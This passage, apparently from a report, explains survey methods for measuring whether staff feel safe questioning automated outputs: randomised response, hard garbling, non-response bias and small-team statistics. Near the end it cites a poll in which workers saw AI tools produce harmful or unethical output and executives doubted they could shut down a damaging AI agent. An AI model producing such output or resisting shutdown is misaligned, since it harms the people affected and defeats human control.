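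| What the other 340 do when the die says "yes" | Total who say "yes" | Chance that a "yes" is true | Estimate from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All obey | 173 | 35% | 15% |
| Half obey | 117 | 51% | −6% |
| None obey | 60 | 100% | −28% |

In the last row, a "yes" is as incriminating as a "yes" to a direct question from the employer, so the 60 also have a strong reason to say "no". The employer gets an estimate below zero and can't correct it without knowing how many people ignored the die.

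Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, use game theory to make this argument formally. If everyone acts in their own interest and correctly predicts what others will do, randomised response is strategically equivalent to asking directly, because in both cases the respondent decides whether a "yes" goes on the record, and a frightened person will choose "no". Lars Ljungqvist had already analysed in 1993 how respondents' expected utility affects whether they tell the truth under such schemes, according to a lecture by QuantEcon, a project that teaches economics through programming.

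The list experiment has the same weakness in an organisation. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that staff may be told to agree with the smallest plausible number of statements if a high count would incriminate a manager.

Chassang and Zehnder tested the theory in laboratory games where fear of retaliation made people reluctant to report the truth. They ran 36 sessions at the University of Lausanne in 2015 with 720 students, who earned an average of 37 Swiss francs each. They held half of the treatments in the spring. In the autumn they added "social learning" treatments, in which players could also learn from other people's experience.

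The theory predicted that randomised response would be equivalent to direct questioning, but it worked much better than that in the first set of sessions. In the 2019 version of *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder explain this with a standard model of players who are only partly rational, and so don't take full advantage of the chance to disobey. But when players could learn from others, their behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that randomised response "cannot be used systematically in organizational settings".

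That last step assumes that employees are more like the autumn students than the spring ones, which seems fair for a survey that the same people take every year and discuss with each other. An employer that used randomised response only once, with staff who had never seen it, could reasonably hope for results closer to those from spring.

### Hard garbling

Chassang and Zehnder's alternative is hard garbling, in which software randomly changes some of the answers. Staff answer the question normally. The software always records a "yes" as "yes", but it records a "no" as "yes" with a known probability. Respondents can't skip the randomization, as they can when asked to roll a die themselves.

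Let p be the share of staff who intend to say "yes", and let g be the probability that the software flips a "no". The recorded share of "yes" answers, r, consists of everyone who meant it plus a fraction g of everyone else:

r = p + g(1 − p)

Multiplying out gives r = g + p(1 − g), so the employer can recover the true share with

p = (r − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose an employer asks 400 people whether this statement is true of them: "I let an output stand that I thought wrong because I feared the consequences." The software flips 20% of the "no" answers, and the results show 32% "yes". The estimate is (0.32 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.15, so about 15% of staff meant "yes". In numbers of people, the result looks like this:

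| | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 people who meant "yes" | 60 | 0 |
| 340 people who meant "no" | 68 | 272 |

Of the 128 people with a recorded "yes", only 60 meant it. A manager who saw the file and picked one of them at random would have a 47% chance of picking someone who meant it.

This protection has a cost in precision. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth because of chance, is

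√(r(1 − r) / n) / (1 − g)

With these numbers, the standard error is 0.029, compared with 0.018 for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. The 95% margin of error grows from about 3.5 percentage points to 5.7, and the employer would need nearly 1,070 respondents to match the precision of 400 direct answers. However, frightened people may not answer a direct question truthfully, and if half of them say "no", the estimate will be precise but too low.

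#### Why it doesn't unravel

As people lose their nerve, a "yes" becomes more incriminating with the die but less incriminating with hard garbling, because the software still changes a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". If only 5% of staff dare to say "yes", a recorded "yes" has a 21% chance of being genuine, and if 1% dare, the chance is 5%. Since speaking up becomes safer as fewer people do it, there is always some reason for the next person to do so.

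Boudreau and colleagues also point out that answering "no" protects a worker less than before, because the software may record it as "yes" anyway. Since an honest "yes" also carries less risk, a frightened worker has less reason to lie.

Hard garbling protects staff least where the most people have kept quiet out of fear. If half of the staff have done so, the same arithmetic gives an 83% chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine. The employer would have to flip many more answers to give the same protection, though staff might also be somewhat safer because so many of their colleagues would have a "yes" recorded too.

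#### Setting it up

Hard garbling works only for yes-or-no questions, and it protects only people who answer "yes", because a recorded "no" is always a real "no". The employer therefore has to word the question so that "yes" is the risky answer. "I feel comfortable questioning the system's output" would leave the staff who need protection exposed, because they would answer "no".

The employer also has to decide how the software selects which answers to flip. Safely Report's *Garbling*, the documentation for a survey program that uses the method, describes two options. The software can select each person independently, like tossing a weighted coin, or it can work in blocks, so that with a rate of 20% it picks exactly two out of every ten people in advance. Independent selection can fail in a small group because the software might flip nobody's answer. On a shift of eight, a 20% rate leaves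 a 17% chance of this, and every recorded "yes" would then be genuine.

Blocks also make the estimate more precise, because the employer knows exactly how many people the software picked. In the example with 400 staff, picking exactly 80 people would reduce the standard error from 0.029 to about 0.020, by the formula in Boudreau and colleagues, recovering most of the precision lost to garbling. However, blocks protect people less well if the data leaks. If a supervisor learns that the software picked exactly one person on a shift of five, and that the file contains two "yes" answers, the supervisor can work out that at least one of them is real.

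It is best to have the software randomly flip answers to only one or two questions. Suppose it does this for three questions about fear, and a frightened worker says "yes" to all of them. If each answer is flipped independently, a worker who said "no" three times has less than a 1% chance of ending up with three recorded "yes" answers, so that record is almost as revealing as an open admission. Ordinary questions on the same form can also weaken deniability. If a worker with a recorded "yes" also ticked "very difficult" for talking to the supervisor, the "yes" is much harder to explain as a random flip.

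Finally, staff have to believe that the software does what the employer says. With a die, they can see the randomness. Boudreau and colleagues accept that randomised response may be the better choice for a one-off survey by an organisation that people don't trust. An employer that wants to use hard garbling should have an outside body run the software, preferably one that will return next year and has a reputation to lose.

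### The trial in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory, at two factories owned by a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They wanted to know how many workers had been threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed by their line supervisor in the past year. More than 90% of managers were men, and about 80% of the workers surveyed were women.

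The fieldwork ran from September to November 2021, according to the trial's registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations* (Boudreau, 2021). Female interviewers from a Bangladeshi research institute phoned workers outside working hours, after asking them to suggest a time when they could talk in private. For each kind of harassment, the interviewer read out a list of actions, and the worker said "yes" if any of them had happened, without saying which.

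The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers, 63% of those they had tried to recruit. Most of the others had simply been unreachable by phone. They randomly varied three features of the interview:

- **Hard garbling.** Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the system flipped 20% of the "no" answers.
- **Team identifiers.** Some interviewers asked for the worker's production line and supervisor, and others left these questions out.
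- **Rapport.** Some interviewers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions.

Interviewers explained the garbling before asking about harassment, and promised workers that if they answered "yes", "you won't be the only one saying YES". The interviewers heard the true answers, but typed in a numeric code that hid them from everyone else. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure for entering the codes, so the researchers dropped all 101 of that person's interviews. They also dropped one with a worker under 18, leaving 2,143 interviews.

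The table shows how much each feature changed the share of workers who reported harassment. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| | Rate with direct questions | Hard garbling, in points | No team identifiers, in points | Rapport, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 (1.5) | +1.0 (2.5) | +1.1 (2.0) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | +4.4 (1.2) | +2.8 (1.8) | −0.9 (2.0) |
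| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | +4.8 (1.1) | +0.5 (2.0) | +1.9 (1.8) |

Hard garbling increased reports of threats by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. The percentages differ so much mainly because the reporting rates started at different levels. In each case, the share of workers who said "yes" rose by between four and five percentage points.

Neither of the other two features had a statistically significant effect. In a later abstract of the study, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues write that these features "do not increase reporting", but the results don't support such a strong claim. The standard errors are large enough that leaving out the team questions could have increased reports of threats or physical harassment by as much as garbling did. The trial also didn't test full anonymity. The researchers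 got the workers' phone numbers from the company, so workers still had reason to worry about being identified even if the interviewer didn't ask for their production line.

The estimated effects of rapport on reports of threats and sexual harassment were positive among women and negative among men. Boudreau and colleagues think small talk with an unknown woman may have made men suspicious, though the differences could be due to chance. Garbling seemed to work particularly well on men, increasing their reports of threats by 12 percentage points, compared with about three for women.

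The three features may also work better together. Combining garbling, rapport and leaving out team questions increased reports of threats by more than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense, because garbling reassures only people who believe it protects them.

#### Whether the extra reports were true

Nobody knows how much harassment took place, so the trial can't show directly that the extra reports were accurate. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers didn't invent harassment, given how much stigma victims face and how few reported any when asked directly. A worker might still falsely accuse a supervisor in order to take the job, so they checked whether garbling had a larger effect on workers with at least eight years of schooling, whom factories tend to promote. The effect was not consistently larger for those workers.

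Confusion about the garbling could also have explained the gains, because the average worker had less than seven years of schooling. Before the sensitive questions, the interviewers tested whether workers understood the garbling, and about 9% got at least one of the two test questions wrong. When the researchers recalculated the results as if all these workers had answered "no" to harassment, the gains shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained significant.

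It is less clear whether workers were responding to the garbling itself or to the interviewers' reassuring description of it. The script said that the system made it "safe to report an issue", which workers who were questioned directly didn't hear. To check, the researchers asked everyone another sensitive question, this time without garbling, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave. Workers who had just heard the reassurance were no more likely than the others to say "yes". That suggests they understood that the protection had ended, but Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle the question.

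#### What garbled answers can show about teams

The employer can also learn about teams without learning about individuals. Boudreau and colleagues extended the formula above to estimate how many intended "yes" answers each team was likely to contain. They estimated that 72% of teams had at least one worker who reported threats, 25% had at least one who reported physical harassment and 40% had at least one who reported sexual harassment. The company therefore could not have solved the problem by dismissing a few supervisors. Few teams had more than one such worker, so a rule requiring two complainants before an investigation would have missed most cases.

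A large employer could ask the same question about software. If nearly every team has one person who is afraid to challenge it, the cause is probably something all the teams share, such as a target or a rule about approvals. If the fear is concentrated in a few teams, the cause is more likely to be their managers.

#### The follow-up

*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a larger trial and reports that the team has already repeated its main result in a separate community survey and in a pilot. The trial was to cover 5,377 workers at three to five Bangladeshi factories that supply an international clothing company, with interviews between December 2025 and February 2026.

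Its most interesting group is the one for whom the system flips only 1% of "no" answers. A "yes" from this group is almost certainly genuine. In the earlier example, where 15% of staff meant "yes", the chance would be 95%. If 1% works as well as 20%, employers could get honest answers with almost no loss of precision. That result would also mean that staff respond more to the idea of deniability than to its amount, and employers might then hesitate to rely on protection that works mainly because people overestimate it.

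The plan deals with two other weaknesses of the first trial. The scripts for direct and garbled questions now contain reassurances that are as similar as possible. The interviewers also ask whether an accident has killed anyone at the factory, and the researchers can check the answers against newspaper reports. If garbling produces more false reports of deaths, some of the extra reports of harassment may be false too.

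The trial's registry entry, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026), gives 31 March 2026 as the planned end date. The trial had no results when the researchers last updated the entry in January 2026, and none appear to have been published since.

### From harassment to software

No published trial has used hard garbling to ask whether staff feel able to question automated outputs. The same mathematics applies to any yes-or-no question, but the size of the effect may differ for this one.

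Garbling helps only people who know the truth and are afraid to tell it. Almost all victims of harassment know what happened to them, but a worker who let a doubtful score stand might have been afraid, busy or unsure, and may not remember which. Garbling also can't help Joan, who hardly ever checks a score and so has no doubts to report.

The garment workers were also reporting what someone else had done to them, whereas an employee who admits to letting a bad output through is reporting their own failure. Such employees may be just as afraid, but they fear blame as well as retaliation, and some will have persuaded themselves that the output was probably fine. In an office where challenging the software is merely awkward, few people will be hiding anything, so garbling would add noise for little gain.

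False reports are a bigger worry here than in the factories, because saying that you were afraid to contradict a computer doesn't carry the stigma of saying that a supervisor harassed you. Someone who wants the employer to scrap the software could falsely say "yes" without much embarrassment, and garbling would make that answer as deniable as a true one. Even in the laboratory, Chassang and Zehnder found that false accusations caused a small but persistent bias.

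A small staff is the main practical obstacle to garbling answers. At a hotline with 40 workers, a garbled estimate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 18 points, before accounting for other sources of noise in small teams. A manager there would do better to have an outsider run a short confidential survey, with no comment boxes and few breakdowns, followed by a few private conversations. An employer with several thousand staff could garble only the question about fear and ask the rest normally.

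Garbling is also the wrong method for finding faulty outputs. The people who maintain the software can't fix a fault if all they know is that about 15% of workers have seen a wrong score. Fault reports need a separate channel, where staff can describe a case in detail and someone can ask them follow-up questions.

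## Missing respondents, small teams and change over time

Anonymity and garbling protect only people who fill in the survey. A hotline worker who hides doubts from a supervisor may also keep them out of the survey by not opening it. If many people do this, the results will have non-response bias, the error that arises when those who do not answer differ from those who do.

### Who does not answer

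In 2017 the US government emailed some of its staff a link for anyone thinking of not taking part in its yearly questionnaire, the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey. About 112,000 people received the link, and those who clicked it had to give their main reason before they could opt out. *Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey* (Lewis, 2020) reports that 485 people opted out this way. The most common reason was that survey results never changed anything in their workplace (29.2%), followed by worries about confidentiality (24.0%) and being too busy (15.2%).

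The top two reasons for not answering a survey are futility and fear, which also keep people quiet at work. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) found that most of the 40 employees interviewed had at some time kept a concern from their bosses. Such employees may see little point in raising concerns in a survey, or think it just as risky.

Only about 1.5% of eligible staff clicked the link, so the 485 may not be typical. Lewis found they resembled other non-respondents in gender, minority status and supervisory rank. But someone who takes the trouble to explain a refusal is probably angrier or more worried than someone who deletes the email, and personnel records don't record such feelings.

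Researchers separate active non-respondents, who have decided not to answer, from passive ones, who mean to answer but never get round to it. *Organizational survey response* (Spitzmüller and Glenn, 2006) reviews studies that asked people whether they would complete a future survey and then sent them one. Only 10–15% said in advance that they would not. Most non-respondents were passive, and their attitudes to the organisation were much like those of people who answered. The active ones were less satisfied and less committed, and when researchers emailed to ask why they hadn't answered, those who replied expressed hostility towards the survey's sponsor.

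Passive non-response has several causes. Kang (2012), in *Nonresponse bias and Survey Outcome Representativeness*, distinguishes military personnel whom the survey never reached from those who were on leave, overworked or unable to open it. *Employee Surveys Administered Online*, a field study of military and civilian workers, found that problems with the online format discouraged people from completing a survey about their workplace. If half of a hotline's staff miss a survey because of a broken link, the manager has much less reason to worry than if half refuse.

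Many of the studies that Spitzmüller and Glenn reviewed used students, who don't depend on their university for a salary, but studies of employees have found similar results. Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues (2000), in *Employee attitude surveys*, studied 194 employees and found that those who said they would refuse a survey were less satisfied with their supervisors, though not with their pay, and more likely to think that their employer ignored the results. Mueller, Voelkle and Hattrup (2011), in *On the relationship between job satisfaction and non-response in employee attitude surveys*, tracked who actually responded at an electronics company over four years. Employees who were less satisfied one year were less likely to answer the next, and including satisfaction with supervisors improved the prediction. At a hotline, workers who disagree with a score also have to argue about it with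 their supervisor.

Spitzmüller and Glenn report that early comparisons between people who answered surveys and people who didn't found few and inconsistent differences in attitude. They attribute part of the confusion to studies that grouped deliberate and passive non-respondents together.

Tawfik, Shanafelt and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Health Record Use Patterns Among Well-Being Survey Responders and Nonresponders*, used health record data to study non-response among 477 primary care doctors. Those who never answered had a median of 5.9 appointments per working day, against 9.2 for those who always did, so they don't seem to have been too busy with patients to respond. A statistical model estimated burnout at 52% among non-respondents, compared with 28% among respondents. The model was only slightly better than chance at identifying who was burnt out, so the 52% is a rough figure.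 Even if it is right, burnout among all the doctors would be only 31%, because they had returned four-fifths of the surveys.

Rhodes, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Not Talking?*, found a larger difference in American obstetrics and gynaecology clinics, where nurse practitioners, midwives and similar staff who skipped a well-being survey were nearly ten times as likely to leave in the following quarter as those who answered. Some may have been too unhappy to answer, while others may have already accepted another job and had little reason to respond. Atalan, a company that promotes the study, has a commercial interest in the finding because it offers software that predicts resignations from hospital data, according to MyChesCo's *Atalan Study Finds Hospitals’ Employee Surveys Miss Clinicians Most Likely to Quit*.

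None of these studies covered questioning automated outputs. Their findings make it likely that people who skip such a survey are less comfortable questioning outputs than those who answer it, but don't show how much less.

### The range behind a percentage

Suppose an employer surveys all 200 of its staff. 120 answer, and 90 of those 120 say they are comfortable questioning the system. The employer reports 75%.

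If all 80 missing people would have said they were uncomfortable, the true figure is 90 out of 200, or 45%. If all 80 would have said they were comfortable, it is 170 out of 200, or 85%. In general,

true share = share who answered × comfort among them + share who didn't × comfort among those

If 60% of staff respond and 75% of them are comfortable questioning automated outputs, the comfortable share of all staff is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × m, where m is the unknown comfortable share among those who didn't respond. Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the total can be anywhere from 45% to 85%. This range is 40 points wide because 40% of staff didn't answer, and it would be just as wide for an employer with 200,000 staff and the same response rate.

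The employer can narrow the range only by assuming something about the missing 80.

| Assumption about the 80 who didn't answer | Share of all 200 who would say they are comfortable |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45–85% |
| They are no more comfortable than those who answered | 45–75% |
| 50 are passive and just like those who answered; the other 30 refused and are no more comfortable | 64–75% |
| Their comfort is at most 20 points lower, and no higher | 67–75% |
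| They are just like those who answered | 75% |

Reporting 75% for the whole staff relies on the assumption in the last row. The second row is easier to defend, given the research on unhappy employees, but it could still be wrong if many contented people skipped the survey because they had nothing to complain about. The third row assumes 30 refusers, or 15% of staff. That figure is the top of the range in Spitzmüller and Glenn, which is based largely on studies of students.

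A conventional margin of error doesn't cover any of this. For 120 answers it would be about eight points either way, and it would allow only for the luck of the draw in choosing whom to ask. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, want pollsters to report a "total margin of error" that includes the worst that non-response could do. If r is the response rate and N the number of answers, it is

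½ × √(r² / N + (1 − r)²)

With r = 0.6 and N = 120, this comes to 20.2 points on either side of 65%, the midpoint of the range. If the employer asked everyone, the first term drops out, leaving exactly 20 points, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the missing respondents.

Weighting is a common remedy for uneven response rates. If night workers are half of the staff but gave only a third of the answers, each of their answers counts for more. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026), a guide for federal agencies, recommends considering weighting when response rates differ a lot between groups. It also advises agencies to compare the demographics of respondents with those of the whole workforce when response is low or uneven.

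Weighting works only if the night workers who answered resemble the night workers who didn't. Rogelberg and colleagues found that people who refused to respond differed in their attitudes but not in work-related demographics, so an employer's respondents could match its workforce perfectly on those demographics and still give a biased result. *The Reporting of Nonresponse Analyses in Survey Research* (2007) found that fewer than a third of survey studies included any analysis of non-response, even a limited check like this one.

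Getting more answers helps more than using more sophisticated statistics. If 180 of the 200 had answered and 135 of them were comfortable, the reported figure would still be 75%, but the range would shrink to 67.5–77.5%. To take part, staff who have little time need 15 quiet minutes during the shift, and those who think surveys are pointless need to see that the last one led to something.

### Six out of eight

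Now suppose all eight workers on one shift answer, and six say they are comfortable. That is 75% again, but one person changing their answer would move it by 12.5 points.

The usual margin of error fails with such small numbers, as it would give a range of 45% to 105%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. For a share p among n people, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

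where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 8, the interval runs from about 41% to 93%.

Everyone on the shift answered, and six of the eight said they were comfortable, so there is no uncertainty about that count. An interval calculated from it estimates how comfortable people in general would be if they worked on this shift, with this supervisor and this software. The calculation treats the eight as a random sample from an imaginary population of such workers, each of whom answers independently.

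A manager needs the interval to judge whether this supervisor is better than another, but not to count how many people on the shift are uncomfortable today. For that comparison, the interval is probably too narrow because teammates' answers aren't independent. When a supervisor shouts at one worker over a score, the other seven hear about it. The interval also doesn't account for missing people. If the shift had ten members and two didn't answer, the share who would say they are comfortable could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, before any allowance for chance.

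Ranking teams is especially risky. Suppose an employer has 20 teams of eight, and every employee has the same 75% chance of saying they are comfortable. On average, all eight members would say so in about two teams, and four or fewer would say so in about two others. The employer might praise the supervisors of the first two teams and investigate the supervisors of the other two, although the teams' results differ only by chance.

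### Averaging a team

Whether an average describes a team depends on how far its members agree. Edmondson's intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams, was 0.39 for psychological safety and 0.03 for internal motivation. Statisticians can use this figure, here called ICC, to work out how reliable the average of k people is:

reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

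For a team of eight, this gives 0.84 for psychological safety but only 0.20 for motivation, so averaging eight people's motivation would reveal very little about their team. Comfort with questioning software could fall anywhere between the two, so an employer has to calculate the figure from its own data on dozens of teams.

The wording of an item also affects whether a team's answers describe the same thing. When eight people respond to "People on this shift can tell the supervisor that a score looks wrong", they are all reporting on the team. Their responses to "I find it easy to tell my supervisor" may describe eight different relationships with the supervisor, because each person is reporting only on themselves.

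Even when people in the same team generally give similar answers, a particular team may be divided. Suppose staff rate how easy it is to challenge a score from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). In one team, all eight people answer 4. In another, six experienced workers answer 5 and two recent recruits answer 1. Both teams average 4, but the second has two people who may be too frightened to question anything.

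A simple check compares the variance of the team's answers with 2, the variance that random ticking would produce on a five-point scale. Dividing the team's variance by 2 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an index of agreement, and researchers often want at least 0.7 before they use an average. The first team scores 1. The second has a variance of 3.4, so its index is below zero and its average doesn't represent any member's answer.

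Breaking the results down by length of service to find the two recruits would risk their privacy, and it may not work. *Attitudes of demographic item non‐respondents in employee surveys* found that participants at a German company who had negative attitudes towards its leadership were more likely to leave demographic questions blank. The people the employer most wants to find may therefore be missing from the breakdown, even though they answered everything else.

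### Comparing this year with last

Employers often trust trends more than single results. OPM's *Time for a check up* reviews three rounds of a staff survey and calls the series more significant than any one result, although some of the questions had changed since the first round. A constant bias cancels out when an employer compares two years, but only if the survey stays the same and the same sort of people answer it.

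In July 2026 the director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in a memo, Kupor's *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (2026), that OPM would stop running the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) and that each agency would run its own survey. Agencies may survey all their staff or a sample, either anonymously or through personal links. A commentary, Federal News Network's *What the OPM memo means for the future of the FEVS* (2026), predicts that the resulting data will not be comparable.

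Three other things can spoil a comparison even if the employer never changes a word of the questionnaire.

#### Staff turnover

Suppose 28 of a hotline's 40 workers (70%) are comfortable questioning the score. If six of the 12 uncomfortable workers resign and nobody who stays changes their mind, the comfortable share rises to 28 out of 34, or 82%. If the hotline then hires six people who have never doubted a score and assume that questioning one would be fine, the share rises to 34 out of 40, or 85%.

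The US federal workforce shrank by an estimated 10.3%, or about 238,000 people, in 2025, according to Semafor's *Federal workers’ mood sank under DOGE, poll finds*. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan organisation, surveyed federal staff after most of the cuts. Its president, Max Stier, told Military Times for *DOD civilian satisfaction scores drop sharply in independent 2025 survey* (2026) that the people who left were probably even more demoralised than those who stayed. If so, including them would have lowered the survey's already low scores. The size of the fall in scores since 2024 is also uncertain. In *Survey finds Trump administration failing to effectively manage government*, the Partnership warns against comparing its results directly with the official survey, partly because it had no staff lists to work from.

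The best remedy is to compare only people who answered in both years. In the hotline example, 28 of the 34 who stayed were comfortable before and after, so nothing had improved. The comparison requires linking each person's answers across years, which an anonymous survey doesn't normally allow. An employer that can't link answers can at least publish how many people left and joined between surveys.

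#### A changed system

The software may also change between surveys. If the people who maintain a risk score fix a database fault, workers will have fewer doubts to raise, and a manager who counts challenges could mistake the drop for reluctance to speak up. A new version can make staff less comfortable questioning outputs for a while, because they no longer know which ones to distrust.

Software updates usually coincide with other changes. At BHR Hospitals, an English hospital trust, the 2025 staff survey coincided with a new electronic patient record and unprecedented numbers of emergency patients, according to the trust's *Our 2025 staff survey results*. If staff there had become less willing to question the software, the survey could not have shown whether the new system or exhaustion was the cause. An employer can get a comparison by introducing an update at some sites first and surveying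 all the sites before and after. Otherwise, it should list every significant update beside the results.

#### Response shift

Training can lower people's ratings of themselves by teaching them what the question means. Before a course, Joan might say that it is "very easy" to tell her supervisor that a score looks wrong, though she has never done it. On the course, she argues against a score while a trainer plays an impatient supervisor. She learns to point to evidence in the file and to keep going after the first "no". Afterwards she says it is "fairly easy". She is now better at challenging scores, but her rating has fallen, and her employer may conclude that the course did harm.

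Researchers call this response shift, a change in the standard by which people judge themselves. One way to detect it is to ask people after the course how easy they now think it was beforehand. If Joan now says "fairly difficult", she has improved by her new standard. But people who have spent a day on a course like to think it helped, and may remember their old selves as worse than they were.

Another way is to have staff judge an invented colleague before and after the course. Suppose "Sam" mentions to a supervisor that a score seems high and drops the matter when the supervisor frowns. Staff rate how firmly Sam challenged the score. Sam's behaviour is the same both times, so if the average rating falls, staff have become stricter about what counts as a challenge.

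Questions about the last time staff had a real doubt are less prone to this problem, but it can still affect them. After training, staff may notice more doubtful scores and remember smaller hesitations, which could raise the number of doubts they keep to themselves.

### When managers are paid for the score

Some companies tie pay to staff survey scores. *Engagement bonuses*, a blog post from Is It Working, says that 10–20% of an executive's yearly bonus typically depends on the scores, and that a few companies do the same for line managers.

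Suppose the supervisor of the shift of eight earns a bonus if 80% of the team say they are comfortable questioning the software. Six do, which is one too few. Listening to the two unhappy workers and changing how the shift deals with doubtful scores might win one of them over by next year. Mentioning the bonus in a team meeting would be quicker, because if the two then don't fill in the survey, the score is six out of six, or 100%. The target even gives the supervisor a reason to get rid of Dennis, who wins more arguments than anyone else but finds every one of them hard.

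Commentators describe several ways employers can influence survey answers. Above the Law's *Employee Engagement* (2018) gives imagined examples of managers who stand behind staff as they answer, or who send them out of the room and complete the form themselves. Energage's *The Risks of Incentivizing Engagement Surveys* warns that companies can schedule a survey to follow good news. Fora's opinion piece *Employee opinion surveys are deeply flawed. Here's why* criticises communications teams who explain the questions to staff so that they give the "right" answer next time. These are warnings and illustrations. Well-documented cases of managers pressing staff to change their answers are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that it rarely happens, because the staff who could report it are the ones under pressure.

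Slightly better evidence supports a milder effect. CustomerThink cites a finding by the polling company Gallup that managers whose companies reward engagement scores become very nice around survey time.

Employers sometimes pay staff to take part in a survey, which is different from paying for good scores. In the study by Tawfik and colleagues, doctors at one group of clinics had to complete the survey to receive their annual clinical bonus. Paying for participation gets answers from people who would otherwise be missing, but some of them may tick anything to get the money, and somebody has to keep a list of who has answered.

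An employer that wants to reward managers would do better to reward them for how they respond to the results. For example, it could check how many fault reports received a reply within two weeks. A supervisor can't improve that figure by pressuring the people who fill in the survey.

### What to publish

A reader needs enough detail to work out the uncertainty without the employer's help. For the 200 staff, the main result might look like this:

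| | |
| --- | --- |
| Exact question | "How easy or difficult is it to tell your supervisor that a score looks wrong?" |
| Who was asked | All 200 staff, 2–20 March |
| Response | 120 answered (60%); last year 141 of 195 (72%) |
| Answers | Very easy 35; fairly easy 55; neither 3; fairly difficult 4; very difficult 3; never had reason to 20 |
| Range for all staff | 45–85% would say "very easy" or "fairly easy" |
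| Changes since last year | 22 people left and 27 joined; one major software update in October |

A response rate should come with the number of people invited and the number who answered. FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reports that OPM's director dismissed the Partnership's published results as a 0.5% response rate, dividing 11,000 answers by two million federal workers. That figure is the share of the workforce who answered, and it is a response rate only if the Partnership invited all two million. NHS England's *Annex 2 to chapter 2* (2018), a template for hospital trusts, has them print the previous year's response rate beside the current one, which helps readers spot a sudden fall.

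Any percentage for a smaller group should come with the number of people who responded. OPM advises agencies to publish nothing for groups of fewer than ten respondents, so the shift of eight would not be reported separately. Combining it with a similar shift protects people's privacy and reduces the noise, though the combined figure may hide a bad supervisor if the other shift has a good one.

OPM also recommends giving the percentages of positive, neutral and negative answers. The full distribution is better because it separates "fairly difficult" from "very difficult" and shows how the employer counted people who had nothing to report. In this example, 20 people had never had reason to tell their supervisor that a score looked wrong. The result is 75% (90 out of 120) if the employer includes them and 90% (90 out of 100) if it leaves them out. Either figure is defensible, but the employer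 should choose between them before it sees the answers.

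## What published surveys of workers report

Few published surveys measure whether workers feel able to question an automated output. Those that cover something similar seldom report the exact question, the response rate and the size of each group together, so readers may have to search to find out what a percentage refers to.

The closest match is a 2026 poll by Writer, a company that sells businesses AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* gives three of its results:

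- 28% of employees had seen an AI tool at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased.
- 30% of employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour inside the company, because they feared retaliation.
- 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

### Who answered Writer's questions

Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence ran the survey between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, questioning 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees. All the employees used generative AI at work, and all the executives worked for companies that allowed it.

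HRreview reports that all the respondents were in the UK, but Writer's press release lists the US, the UK, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany. The download page for Writer's full report, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), leaves out Ireland and Benelux and adds Australia.

According to the download page, 50% of the 2,400 people surveyed were senior executives, 25% were managers and 25% were "individual contributors", who manage nobody, so half of the "employees" were managers. Managers usually have less to fear than the people under them, so the 30% may understate fear among ordinary staff. The sample came from six office departments, including finance, legal and sales, and included nobody in jobs such as nursing or hotline work.

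The exact questions are harder to establish. Writer's press release and its longer summary, *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), both omit the three results, and HRreview paraphrases them. The wording matters most for the 30%, because HRreview's description combines feeling unsafe with a reason, fear of retaliation. If employees saw a single statement combining the two, those who felt unsafe for another reason could not answer accurately, and people who tend to agree with any statement would have raised the figure. If employees first said whether they felt safe and then chose a reason, the 30% is more reliable, and the total who felt unsafe may be higher.

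Writer's own wording varies from page to page. In the press release, 35% of executives "aren't very confident" that they could shut down an AI agent that was doing damage. In the summary, the same 35% admit that they couldn't do it immediately, a much stronger claim. On the download page, 23% can't stop one. In the press release's headline, 60% of companies plan to lay off people who won't use AI, but the figure is actually 60% of executives. HRreview's three figures may have changed in similar ways between the questionnaire and the article.

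### The gap between executives and employees

The 90% and 30% figures don't contradict each other. Executives may be badly out of touch, but these figures alone don't show it.

Suppose that at every company, 70 of 100 employees feel safe reporting a harmful output and 30 don't. An executive asked "Are your employees comfortable raising concerns about AI?" may think of the majority and answer yes. If nine in ten executives do so, the survey produces exactly Writer's results, even though those executives are right about most of their staff. Subtracting one figure from the other isn't meaningful, because the first is a share of executives and the second is a share of employees.

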